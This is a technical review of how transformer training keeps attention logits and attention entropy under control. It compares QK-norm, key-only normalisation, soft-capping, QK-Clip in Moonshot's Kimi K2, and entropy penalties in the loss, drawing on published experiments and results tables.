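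QK-norm is much better at preventing extreme logits than at preventing sharp attention. In the rescaling test by Wortsman and colleagues, the loss began to worsen when the largest logit was about 1,000. With a head width of 128, a logit that large would require gains of about 9.4 on both queries and keys. The logits of 50,000 that Djolonga and colleagues saw would require gains of about 66. QK-norm can therefore let a model attend to a single token while keeping its logits well below those seen in failed runs.

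Normalisation also interrupts the feedback loop between queries and keys. The gradient for the query weights depends on the keys, whose length is now fixed apart from the gains. Normalisation also divides the gradient that reaches a query by the query's length before normalisation, so doubling that length halves the gradient. This helps explain the runs described earlier, in which query weights kept growing under QK-norm while the loss stayed healthy.

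### What tokens can no longer do

RMSNorm removes almost all information about a vector's length. Tao and colleagues show this by writing the vector as ru, where u sets the direction and r the scale. Without gains, the normalised vector is

RMSNorm(ru) = ru / √(r²c + ε), where c = ‖u‖²/d

Differentiating with respect to r gives a vector of length

ε‖u‖ / (r²c + ε)^(3/2)

If ε is zero, this derivative is zero and length has no effect. Otherwise, it falls roughly as 1/r³ once r is large. If ε is 10⁻⁶, a common choice, and a query's entries have a typical size of 1, doubling the query lengthens the normalised version by less than one part in a million, whereas in ordinary attention it would double every logit of that query. Length still matters for queries with entries of around 0.001 or less, where ε is no longer negligible.

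With QK-norm, two queries that point in the same direction get identical attention weights, even if one was ten times as long before normalisation. Lengthening a key doesn't increase its attention weight either. The learned gains can't restore these differences because every token shares the same gains. When Tao and colleagues ran their key-swapping test on a model with QK-norm, the loss rose by 0.00012, compared with 0.188 for ordinary attention.

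The directions of queries and keys still affect how attention is distributed. A query can point straight at one key or between several. Part of its fixed length can also lie along a direction in which all keys have the same component. This adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, and leaves less length for distinguishing the keys, so attention becomes broader. A key can receive more attention by pointing in a direction that many queries share. But these adjustments use directions that could otherwise represent the tokens' content, and none of them can push a logit past the limit.

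The loss of length information had little consistent effect on how well language models predicted text. Tao and colleagues trained ordinary and QK-norm models at five sizes, with the same data and settings within each size:

| Parameters | Validation loss, ordinary attention | Validation loss, QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 |
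| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 |

QK-norm helped the two smallest models and made almost no difference to the others. Either the models encoded the information carried by vector length in other ways, or more stable training compensated for its removal. That information may still be useful, because QK-MAP, an alternative that encodes a token's magnitude in bounded features, had a lower loss at every model size.

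### Tolerance of high learning rates

An early comparison of stabilising methods also favoured QK-norm. Besides σReparam, Rybakov and colleagues tested eight other methods on their 830-million-parameter language model in 2024, at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08. They then trained the more stable versions on 200 billion tokens at a normal learning rate of 0.0003:

| Method | Highest learning rate that converged | Perplexity at the normal learning rate |
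|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Logits halved | 0.008 | — |
| Clipped softmax | 0.008 | — |
| σReparam | 0.02 | — |
| LayerScale | 0.02 | — |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK-norm and two further normalisations | 0.04 | 10.87 |
| QK-norm and soft-capping | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| Normalised queries, keys and values | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1. LayerScale multiplies each entry of a block's output by a learned number. The version in the last row also removes the usual normalisation before the queries, keys and values.

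Halving the logits helped very little, probably because a constant factor does not stop them from growing. Normalising the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks as well, which had also grown in diverging runs, did not raise the highest stable learning rate. Rybakov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of divergence lies in the queries and keys. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because each setting was run only once and the learning rates tested were far apart.

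The perplexities have a margin of error of about 0.1, so the improvement from QK-norm is probably real. Ordinary attention trained stably at the normal learning rate, so preventing divergence cannot explain the gain. Soft-capping allowed stable training up to the same maximum learning rate as QK-norm but did not improve perplexity. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that such gains may not persist in larger models.

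### Normalising only the keys

QUEST, which Govindarajan and colleagues published in April 2026, lets each token keep control over its own sharpness. It brings every key to length 1, leaves the queries as they are, and omits the division by √d:

zᵢⱼ = ‖qᵢ‖ cos θᵢⱼ

The ranking of the keys depends only on their angles to the query, whose length determines how sharp attention is. A query length of 11.5 can be enough to make attention nearly one-hot among 1,000 keys.

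Govindarajan and colleagues argue that long keys are the more harmful half of the feedback loop. A misleading feature that helps a model early in training can lengthen the keys that carry it until they draw attention away from more useful tokens. Fixing the length of the keys prevents a token from dominating attention in this way.

One experiment used an artificial task in which the model sees a sequence of vectors, each with a class label, and must find the one that comes from a different distribution and output its label. In about half of the examples, the unusual vector also lies close to one fixed vector, which gives the model a shortcut. Models that learn only the shortcut score 50–80% in training but 20–40% on test data.

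Govindarajan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head at six learning rates and five levels of weight decay, using five datasets and five random starts. QUEST reached the correct solution in 58% of runs, more often than ordinary attention or a version that normalises only the queries. The versions with QK-norm almost never reached it. In failed runs with ordinary attention, the keys of the shortcut vectors kept growing.

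They attribute the failure of QK-norm to the loss of length information, since the unusual vector differs from the others partly in length. This explanation seems incomplete, because QUEST also discards the length of the keys. The model's answer comes from a special classification token, which normally starts out the same for every input. In a one-layer model, that token's query is therefore the same for every input, and its length is a single learned constant. QK-norm with a learned scaling factor for each head also has such a constant, so it can represent the same solutions. The difference in success more likely comes from how training reaches those solutions.

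The evidence from real images is more useful. They trained the smallest vision transformer in the study three times with each kind of attention. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet:

| Normalised vectors | Learned scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.6% |
| Keys (QUEST) | None | 73.4% |
| Queries | None | 72.7% |
| Both | One factor per head | 72.5% |
| Both | One gain per entry, shared by heads | 71.6% |
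| Both | One gain per entry and head | 71.9% |

Normalising both queries and keys with one factor per head gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary attention. The versions with a gain for every entry did worse, including the one with shared gains that many language models use. Fixed sharpness may therefore explain only part of the gap to QUEST, and how training adjusts the gains could also matter.

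In larger models, QUEST trained as stably as QK-norm. With the same training recipe, ordinary attention crashed in the base and large vision transformers. After 100 epochs, QUEST reached 79.7% accuracy in the base model and 74.9% in the large one, compared with 79.0% and 72.5% for QK-norm. With a newer recipe, ordinary attention was also stable, and QUEST's accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher. QUEST models were also slightly more robust to deliberately altered images. Under one common attack, the smallest model's accuracy was 56.9% with QUEST and 54.2% with ordinary attention.

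QUEST does not limit the logits, because queries can still grow. In the vision experiments, however, fixing the key lengths also kept query lengths and logit sizes stable, which fits the idea of a feedback loop.

In language models, both QUEST and QK-norm beat ordinary attention, but neither was consistently better than the other. In a 90-million-parameter model trained on WikiText-103, test perplexity was 28.9 with ordinary attention, 28.6 with QK-norm and 28.5 with QUEST. Tao and colleagues trained 190-million-parameter models on a broader mix of text and tested them on a sample of the same dataset. Perplexity was 122.8 with ordinary attention, 116.1 with QUEST and 111.8 with QK-norm. These models are too small to show whether unnormalised queries would remain stable, or be worth having, in a language model with billions of parameters.

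## What do capping the logits and clipping the weights change?

Soft-capping and QK-Clip stop attention logits from becoming extremely large, but both still allow one-hot attention. Soft-capping compresses every logit to keep it below a fixed maximum, both in training and in the finished model. QK-Clip acts only during training, shrinking a head's query and key weights when its largest logit passes a threshold. Moonshot AI trained a trillion-parameter model with QK-Clip and had no loss spikes. In smaller experiments, though, QK-norm has usually done as well or better.

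### Soft-capping

Soft-capping replaces each attention logit z with

c · tanh(z/c)

where c is the cap. For small logits the curve is almost a straight line with slope 1, so they barely change. Large logits level off towards c or −c. Google used this method in Gemma 2, a family of open language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a cap of 50 for the attention layers.

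The slope of the curve, 1 − tanh²(z/c), is the share of the gradient that passes back through the cap. With c = 50:

| Logit before the cap | Logit after the cap | Share of gradient that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 96% |
| 50 | 38.1 | 42% |
| 100 | 48.2 | 7% |
| 200 | 49.97 | 0.1% |

The capped logits can still differ by up to 100, but a gap of 11.5 is enough to put 99% of the weight on one of 1,000 keys. If one key has a logit of 12 and the rest have 0, the cap lowers the 12 only to 11.8, and that key keeps more than 99% of the weight. The cap would have to be below about 5.75 to prevent any of the 1,000 keys from getting 99% of the weight.

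The cap spreads attention when several keys have large logits. Suppose a query has only two keys, with logits of 100 and 90. Without a cap, the first key gets 99.995% of the weight. The cap turns the logits into 48.2 and 47.3, and the first key's share falls to 70%. If the logits are 10 and 0, the gap is the same but the cap hardly changes the weights. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged in ordinary softmax but can change them when the logits are soft-capped, so the cap's effect on sharpness depends on how large the logits are overall.

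The Gemma 2 report includes ablations of distillation, model depth and several other choices, but not of soft-capping. The best evidence on the effect of soft-capping is the comparison by Rybakov and colleagues, in which a cap of 50 made training more stable but did not improve perplexity.

Gemma 2 also caps its final next-token scores at 30. This cap doesn't affect attention directly, but it makes the model harder to analyse. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the cap explains most of the difference between Gemma 2 and other models in how well a linear approximation describes the final step from internal state to output.

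### Why Gemma 3 dropped the cap

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer and the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues among the inspirations for switching from soft-capping to QK-norm. In *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, Ji (2025) says the change made the model more accurate and faster, but gives no measurements.

The gain in speed is plausible because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention have to build in support for the cap. They process the keys in blocks and never store the full table of logits, so the cap must be applied inside the program. Each logit must pass through tanh before it enters the running totals, and the backward pass must multiply by the derivative of tanh. The cap is compatible with processing in blocks because it treats every logit separately.

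Capping the logits also adds work for every pair of tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the longest text Gemma 2 handles, a head with full attention computes about 34 million logits. QK-norm processes only 8,192 queries and 8,192 keys, and it runs before the attention program starts, so that program needs no changes.

### Exploding logits under Muon

Moonshot developed QK-Clip because attention logits kept growing when it trained large models with Muon. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon is becoming the standard optimiser for leading language models.

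In *QK-Clip*, Su (苏, 2025), who helped develop the method, recounts that the largest logit in Moonlight, a Moonshot model with 16 billion parameters, rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. A larger test model had 53 billion parameters, nine billion of them active for each token. Its largest logit soon passed 1,000, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter model. Moonshot's researchers note that logits this large usually bring loss spikes and sometimes divergence, but they do not report a failure in this run.

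They note that an Adam update typically has a few large singular values, whereas a Muon update pushes equally in all directions. They suggest that this makes a Muon update more likely to line up with a direction that the weight matrix already stretches strongly, and to stretch it further. The feedback between query and key weights then amplifies the growth. In Moonlight, weights trained with Muon had more evenly spread singular values than weights trained with Adam, which fits the first step of this argument.

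The argument is incomplete, though, because Moonshot scales Muon's updates to the same typical size as Adam's. At equal size, an update with a few dominant directions changes the weights more along those directions than an update that spreads its effect evenly. Muon may strengthen the leading directions more often, but by less each time. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Muon controlled the singular values of query and key matrices better than AdamW in a small LLaMA model.

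Moonshot's scaling helps explain why Muon's built-in limit on update size isn't enough. It multiplies each update by 0.2√max(n, m), where n and m are the dimensions of the matrix. If the longer side is 7,168, the width of Kimi K2's token vectors, the update's spectral norm is about 17 times the learning rate. With weight decay of 0.1, the upper limit on the weight norm is about 170, compared with 10 for basic Muon.

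Small models can also fail under Muon if training lasts long enough. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two runs of the smallest GPT-2 model that differ only in whether a cap limits the covariance of queries and keys. Both runs had a gradient norm of about 0.4 to 0.5 until step 56,000. In the uncapped run, the norm then rose to 52 by step 64,000 and to 810 million by step 120,000, while the loss rose to 5.18. The capped run's loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1.

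Muon isn't the only optimiser with this problem. Su also found exploding logits in DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained with Adam.

### How QK-Clip works

In ordinary multi-head attention, every training step with QK-Clip includes the following:

1. Compute attention as usual and record M, the largest logit in the head over the whole batch.
2. Update all the weights with the optimiser.
3. If M is above the threshold τ, multiply the head's query weights and key weights by √(τ/M) each.

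Kimi K2 used a threshold of 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, QK-Clip halves both weight matrices, which divides every logit in the head by 4. This has the same effect on attention as raising the head's temperature from 1 to 4. A query's logits of 8, 4, 0 and 0 would become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and its entropy would rise from 0.10 to 1.05 nats. A single extreme pair of tokens can therefore broaden attention throughout the head. Since QK-Clip checks the logits after every step, most corrections should be much smaller.

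A logit can still go above the threshold of 100 before the next correction, because M comes from the weights before the update and the next batch contains different text. A threshold of 100 also doesn't prevent one-hot attention, for the same reason that a soft cap of 50 doesn't.

An early version used one maximum for a whole layer and shrank the weights of all its heads together. Moonshot then found that only a few heads in each layer had exploding logits, so this version was weakening the others unnecessarily. Clipping each head separately fixed this, but Su notes that it is harder to implement when a weight matrix is split across devices.

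Finding the largest logit also takes extra work. FlashAttention-style programs already track the maximum for each query to keep the softmax stable, but they may not return it. Anson and Aitchison point out that an efficient version of QK-Clip needs custom attention code. This code is needed only during training, because clipping changes only the values of the model's weights.

### Handling compressed keys

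Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory when a model generates text. An ordinary transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. With 128 heads and 128 entries per key, as in DeepSeek-V3, the keys alone would take 16,384 numbers per token in every layer. MLA instead stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which each head could reconstruct its own keys and values.

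During generation, the model never actually reconstructs the keys. If c is the compressed vector and W is a head's key matrix, the key is Wc, and its dot product with a query q is

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The model can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored vector.

Rotary position encoding doesn't fit this scheme, so MLA handles position separately. Each logit is the sum of a content part and a position part:

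zᵢⱼ = (qᵢᶜ · kⱼᶜ + qᵢʳ · kⱼʳ) / √d

The content key kᶜ comes from the compressed vector and differs between heads. The position key kʳ is small enough to store in full, and all heads share it.

QK-Clip has to shrink the content and position parts of a head's logit by the same factor, τ/M, without affecting other heads. For the content part, it multiplies the query and key weights each by √(τ/M), as usual. Shrinking the shared position key would change the logits of every head in the layer, so QK-Clip leaves that key unchanged and multiplies the head's position-query weights by the full factor τ/M.

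### The Kimi K2 run

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, with about 32 billion active per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, which combines Muon, weight decay and QK-Clip, and the loss curve had no spikes.

Logits first passed the threshold of 100 at around step 7,000 of about 220,000. For a long time afterwards, Muon's updates kept raising the largest logits and QK-Clip kept bringing them back to 100. In the first 70,000 steps, about 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (12.7%) needed clipping at least once. After that, every head's largest logit stayed below 100 and clipping stopped. Su attributes the decline in logits to weight decay and suggests that QK-Clip mainly helps a model through early training.

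This is good evidence that MuonClip works at a very large scale, but weaker evidence that clipping prevented a failure, because Moonshot did not publish a run of Kimi K2 without clipping. The 53-billion-parameter model shows that logits can grow quickly under Muon, but not how the larger model's loss would have behaved without clipping.

To check whether clipping does any harm, Moonshot trained two three-billion-parameter models, one with plain Muon and the other with MuonClip at a threshold of 30. Their loss curves were almost the same, and their benchmark scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

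### Alternatives that Moonshot rejected

Moonshot objected that soft-capping limits the logits without stopping the growth of the dot products that enter the cap. Su found in tests that these did keep growing. This may be because Adam and Muon rescale the gradient. If the cap shrinks all the gradients of a weight matrix by the same factor, the optimiser can largely undo this, so the updates stay about the same size. Still, capping did prevent failure in the small models of Xie and colleagues, so growth before the cap isn't always harmful.

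QK-norm seemed incompatible with MLA because it requires each head's full keys, which the model doesn't compute during generation. Moonshot tried a partial version that normalised the shared position key and both parts of the query, but not the content keys. This controlled the logits, but the model performed very poorly on long texts.

Lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights, or increasing their weight decay, didn't work for Moonshot either. A lower learning rate did work for Anson and Aitchison, including in models with MLA. Scale may explain the disagreement, since logits tend to cause more trouble in larger models, and Anson and Aitchison's runs were short.

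### QK-norm without the full keys

*QK-Normed MLA*, which researchers at Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen published in June 2026, solves the compatibility problem with a small change to what the model stores. If s is the root mean square of the key Wc and γ is the vector of learned gains, RMSNorm turns the key's dot product with a query into

q · (γ ⊙ Wc) / s = (Wᵀ(γ ⊙ q)) · c / s

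The gains are the same for every token, so the model can apply them to the query. Only s depends on the earlier token, and it is a single number for each head or group of heads that shares keys. The model computes the full key once when a token arrives, stores 1/s and discards the key. The logits are the same as with ordinary QK-norm on the full keys, apart from rounding. The model normalises the position parts separately, which is easy because it stores the position key in full.

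In a test with a single layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, the extra numbers increased the stored data by 2.8%. Generation slowed by 1.4% on average over contexts from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, and by at most 1.9%.

The researchers then compared QK-norm with QK-Clip in MLA models with 400 million parameters. They used Muon, 100 billion training tokens and a clipping threshold of 100:

| Measure | QK-Clip | QK-norm |
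|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on eight tasks | 44.75% | 46.33% |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 16.28 | 14.18 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The QK-norm model had higher accuracy than the QK-Clip model on seven of the eight tasks and a lower training loss throughout. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold to 0.02, the QK-Clip model diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm model remained stable.

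These results weaken Moonshot's main reason for not using QK-norm, but they don't show that QK-norm would have been better for Kimi K2. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, QK-norm helped only the smallest models, so an advantage at 400 million parameters may not hold for larger models. No model was trained without both methods, so we can't tell whether QK-norm helped or clipping did harm. Moonshot's partial QK-norm had also failed on long texts, and the tests with up to 256,000 tokens measured only speed.

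### Other comparisons with QK-norm

Anson and Aitchison also found that QK-Clip worked poorly at high learning rates. They tested thresholds of 30 and 100 in one-billion-parameter models trained with Muon. At a learning rate of 0.0003, all the methods performed similarly. At 0.003, QK-Clip did worse than the alternatives, especially with MLA, and at 0.03 it did not keep training stable. QK-norm had the best results overall. Their own method, which adjusts the learning rates of the query and key weights, performed nearly as well as QK-norm with ordinary attention and made training about 10% faster.

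A likely reason for QK-Clip's instability is that it corrects the weights only after a logit has become too large. At a high learning rate, the logits can change a lot in one step, and clipping does not slow these changes.

Clipping did much better when Xie and colleagues used it to rescue failing runs, though they rescaled the queries and keys rather than the weights. In four runs, the validation loss was within 0.007 nats of the loss with QK-norm. These runs lasted fewer than 5,000 steps, so they are weak evidence about which method is better over a full training run.

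*DriveZero* (2026), a study of self-driving systems, favours QK-Clip partly because it wanted a vision model that could later run with 16-bit numbers. It set the threshold at 1,000. Clipping avoided the loss spikes that occurred in training without it. The model's 16-bit and 32-bit outputs also differed less with QK-Clip than with QK-norm or neither method.

### Heads that need large logits

A fixed threshold can also interfere with heads that work normally. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fully trained model. Between 26 and 28 heads exceeded Moonshot's threshold of 100, and all were attention-sink heads, whose large logits come from constant bias terms in the queries and keys.

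Fine-tuning this model with QK-Clip at the usual threshold would shrink those heads' weights by a large factor at the first step. The clipping would also be unnecessary, because the largest logit changed by less than 1% during fine-tuning with either AdamW or Muon. For their MuonClip baseline, the researchers instead set each head's threshold 10% above that head's largest logit in the first ten steps.

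### Newer models

Some models released in 2026 also change how Muon treats attention heads. Standard Muon equalises the singular values of an update to the whole query or key matrix, which covers all the heads in a layer. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon Split, a version used in GLM-5, a large language model with MLA, that processes each head's part of the update separately.

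Updating each head separately stops a head with large gradients from influencing the updates of other heads, but it doesn't limit the logits. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, splitting the updates by head lowered the loss faster at first but gave a slightly higher final loss than standard Muon, 3.280 compared with 3.278. The lowest final loss, 3.272, came from processing the query and key weights in random groups of six heads. The comparison didn't include logit size, so it doesn't show whether splitting can replace clipping.

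*Kimi K3*, research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, reports that Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 also uses per-head Muon. The overview does not mention QK-Clip, so it is unclear whether Moonshot still needs it. The architecture has also changed. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that cannot have entropy collapse in the usual sense because it has no softmax over keys. The other 24 use MLA with an added gate. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention replaces those 24 layers, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

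## Can attention entropy be controlled directly through the training loss?

A term in the training loss can raise or lower attention entropy, but it protects against collapse less reliably than a limit on the logits. The term's gradient fades as attention approaches one-hot, so it has to act before a head collapses. The clearest success so far comes from small reinforcement-learning models. Nobody seems to have published a large language model pretrained with such a term.

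### Rewarding, punishing or bounding entropy

The simplest terms subtract or add a multiple of the entropy. If L is the ordinary loss, H the average attention entropy and λ a positive constant, training minimises one of these:

L − λH, which rewards high entropy

L + λH, which punishes high entropy

Subtracting attention entropy from the training loss pushes every head towards spreading its attention evenly, while adding it pushes every head towards one-hot attention. Only the ordinary loss keeps heads from reaching these extremes.

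In a simplified case, the strength λ acts as a softmax temperature. Suppose the loss is linear in one query's attention weights aⱼ, so that each unit of weight on key j adds dⱼ to it. The weights that minimise Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ − λH are then proportional to exp(−dⱼ/λ). With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 keys, the best solution still puts 99% of the weight on one key if its d is 0.115 lower than every other key's. A weak reward for entropy therefore allows nearly one-hot attention wherever it reduces the loss enough.

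A band penalty acts only on heads that are too sharp or too diffuse. If head h has entropy H_h and target T_h, and the margin is m, its penalty is

(H_h − T_h)² if |H_h − T_h| > m, and 0 otherwise

This raises the entropy of a head below the band, lowers that of a head above it, and has no effect in between.

### Why the pull fades

Raising logit j changes the weight on key k at the rate aₖ(δⱼₖ − aⱼ), where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σₖ aₖ log aₖ gives

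∂H/∂zⱼ = −Σₖ (log aₖ + 1) aₖ (δⱼₖ − aⱼ) = −aⱼ (log aⱼ + H)

In the four-key example from the start, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, this gradient is −0.34 for the leading key, so rewarding entropy lowers that key's logit. With logits 10, 5, 0 and 0, the gradient is only −0.03, although attention is much sharper and needs a larger correction.

The pull fades further with larger logits. If one key leads all the others by the same gap g and has weight p, the gradient for its logit simplifies to −p(1 − p)g. For 1,000 keys:

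| Gap | Weight on the leading key | Entropy (nats) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 50% | 4.1 | −1.7 |
| 11.5 | 99% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.00004 | −0.00004 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 0.000000003 | −0.000000003 |

Penalizing the squared distance between entropy and a target doesn't solve this. Squaring multiplies the gradient by twice the distance, and when entropy is below the target, that factor is at most twice the target.

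The ordinary loss's gradient also shrinks by a factor of p(1 − p), because it passes through the same softmax. The entropy term therefore doesn't lose strength relative to the ordinary loss at that query, but neither can move the logits much. All queries in a head share the same weight matrices, so queries that haven't collapsed contribute most to the updates. If every query has collapsed, Adam can partly compensate by scaling up the small remaining gradients.

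An entropy term in the loss may have little time to prevent attention entropy from falling. *S³* (2026) measured attention entropy on the same ten reasoning texts across saved checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and found that the entire fall occurred within roughly the first 2% of training steps. The run was healthy, so this fall wasn't a collapse, but a term switched on later would have had to reverse it rather than prevent it.

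Methods that limit the logits don't depend on this gradient. QK-Clip and QK-norm act just as strongly when the softmax is saturated, and soft-capping keeps its output below the cap even though its own gradient shrinks. An entropy term doesn't cap the logits, and it has no effect on logit growth that leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

### Broader attention in a hate-speech classifier

An early experiment used a reward for attention entropy to reduce bias rather than to stabilize training. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT to detect hate speech. Such classifiers often flag harmless sentences because they contain words like "woman" or "Muslim". To make the model consider more of the sentence, they subtracted 0.01 times the attention entropy of each of its 12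 layers from the loss.

The bias score measures how well the classifier separated hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same group, with 50% being chance. On English data about misogyny, it rose from 71.0% without the entropy term to 80.1% with it. The F1 score for hateful tweets in the ordinary test set, which combines precision and recall, went from 70.2% to 70.8%, so there was no apparent loss of performance there. On Italian data, the bias score was close to chance both with the term (48.6%) and without it (47.3%).

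Broader attention probably did not produce the improvement. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the attention weights over heads and then applied a second softmax before computing entropy. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so a second softmax makes them almost equal. In a 30-token message, even a one-hot average would have a measured entropy of 3.37 nats, compared with a maximum of 3.40. Over all 12 layers, the entropy term could change the loss by no more than 0.004. The model with the entropy term also trained for a fixed 20 epochs, while ordinary BERT trained for up to 30 with early stopping, which could explain some of the improvement.

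### Steering entropy towards a target

The strongest evidence that an entropy term can prevent collapse comes from Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*. They trained transformers to estimate how much future reward an action would bring, using recorded data from simulated robot tasks. Each number describing the robot's situation or its action was one token. On five tasks of moving two cubes, the average success rate of an ordinary transformer fell from 46% to 6% as the model grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters. Attention entropy also fell, to nearly zero in the largest models.

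Their method adjusts the strength of the reward automatically. Each layer has a positive coefficient α, and the loss includes −αH for that layer. A separate update changes α to reduce

α(H − H*)

where H* is the target. While entropy is below the target, α grows, and while it is above the target, α shrinks. This can partly make up for the fading gradient, because α keeps growing for as long as entropy stays too low. Since α never becomes negative, the method doesn't punish high entropy.

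With this method, the 26-million-parameter model succeeded in 67% of attempts on the same tasks. It also had learned markers that distinguish the robot's situation from its actions, so the entropy term may not account for all of the difference from 6%. But removing only that term also caused a large drop in the success rate. Using a reward of fixed strength or a single coefficient for all layers helped less and left some attention too concentrated. QK-norm and σReparam raised entropy and success rates above the ordinary transformer's, but entropy still collapsed in some layers.

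These results may not carry over to language. Dong and colleagues started with a target of 80% of the maximum entropy and tuned it for each group of tasks, ending with 3.0 or 3.5 nats, and 0.5 nats less in the last layer. Attention spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3.0 nats. Attention this broad may suit a robot whose situation depends on many numbers at once, but a language model also needs heads that copy a single earlier word.

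### A band for each head

*Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, by Jha and Reagen, uses a band penalty in small language models. They wanted a model that can work on encrypted text, where nonlinear operations are very slow, so they removed layer normalisation and the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2. This left softmax as the only nonlinearity. Training then failed, and many heads in the deeper layers had entropy near zero while many in the early layers were close to the maximum.

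A learned scaling of the feed-forward layers prevented the collapse. The band penalty came afterwards, to lower the entropy of heads where it was too high. Each head has a target entropy, learned during training as a fraction of the maximum, and the penalty applies only when the head's entropy differs from its target by more than 20% of the maximum. With 128 tokens, the maximum is 4.85 nats, so a head with a target of half the maximum receives no penalty between 1.46 and 3.40 nats.

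The table gives perplexity for 12-layer models except where noted:

| Training data | Standard GPT-2 | Simplified model | Simplified model with entropy penalty and learned temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 128 tokens of context | 2.69 | 3.48 | 3.21 |
| Code, 256 tokens of context | 2.35 | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| Code, 128 tokens of context, 18 layers | 2.56 | 3.24 | 3.13 |
| Books, 512 tokens of context | 21.29 | 28.59 | 26.55 |

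Perplexity fell by 3% to 8% but remained well above that of standard GPT-2. The penalty may not account for all of this improvement, because the models in the last column also learned a temperature for every head and position. On code, these temperatures started at 0.01, which multiplies the logits by 100 under the paper's formula and could reduce excessive entropy without any penalty.

The penalty's strength was 10⁻⁵ for code and 5×10⁻⁵ for books. The total penalty can still be large, because the published code sums the penalties of all queries in a batch instead of averaging them. The learned targets affect only the penalty term of the loss, so training can reduce the penalty by moving a head's target towards its current entropy, without changing the attention.

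### Sharp attention on the wrong tokens

Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention weight, so a loss term that lowers it can make a head focus its attention on the wrong token. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found evidence of this in a model first trained on abstract data. Three of its heads were useful for a later task and had an average entropy of 0.8. The researchers then trained a model without this preparation on the later task, using an entropy term to push three of its heads towards 0.8. Over ten random starts, it did substantially worse than the model with the original heads. Low entropy seems to have been a side effect of what those heads had learned.

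*Learning Consistent Temporal Grounding between Related Tasks in Sports Coaching* (2026) also penalises high entropy, in selected heads of a model that analyses video. The stated aim is to replace attention that is uniform or dominated by sinks with attention focused on relevant parts of the video. But a head that gives all its attention to a sink has zero entropy, so the penalty can't correct it. A separate loss term encourages attention to match that of an easier, related task, which could help guide the heads to the relevant parts.

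If the loss rewards high entropy, the model could reach the target entropy just by weakening a harmless attention sink, without spreading attention more broadly among the other tokens.

### What an average can hide

If five heads have an entropy of 0.8 nats and three have 3.0, their average is about 1.6, but no head has an entropy near that value. A penalty on the average would push the entropies of all eight heads in the same direction.

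Dong and colleagues averaged the attention weights across heads before computing entropy, which can hide even more of the sharpness in individual heads. Their largest model had 32 heads per layer. If each attended to a single, different token, every head would have zero entropy, but the averaged weights would have an entropy of 3.47 nats, above the 3.0-nat target for the cube tasks. Their method therefore doesn't guarantee that individual heads stay broad. The near-zero entropy in their ordinary transformers means that nearly all heads were attending to the same token, so the entropy term may have helped mainly by making heads differ from one another.

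Measuring entropy separately for each head is still not enough to tell whether low entropy is harmful. Qi and colleagues found almost zero entropy both in crashed models and in healthy ones where each token attended mostly to itself. *GeoLAN* (2026) penalises a different quantity that distinguishes these cases, the entropy of the attention matrix's singular values after dividing them by their sum. This spectral entropy is highest when every token attends only to itself, because the singular values are then equal, and zero when all tokens attend only to the same key, because only one singular value is nonzero. But without a mask it is also zero for uniform attention, so it measures the variety of attention patterns, not their sharpness. Computing all the singular values also takes a lot of compute for long texts.

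### Choosing a target

A fixed entropy target in nats is a different fraction of the maximum at different context lengths. Three nats is 65% of the maximum for 100 keys but only 26% for 100,000. In a language model, the number of available keys also changes within a text. The tenth token can attend to only ten keys, so its entropy can't exceed 2.3 nats.

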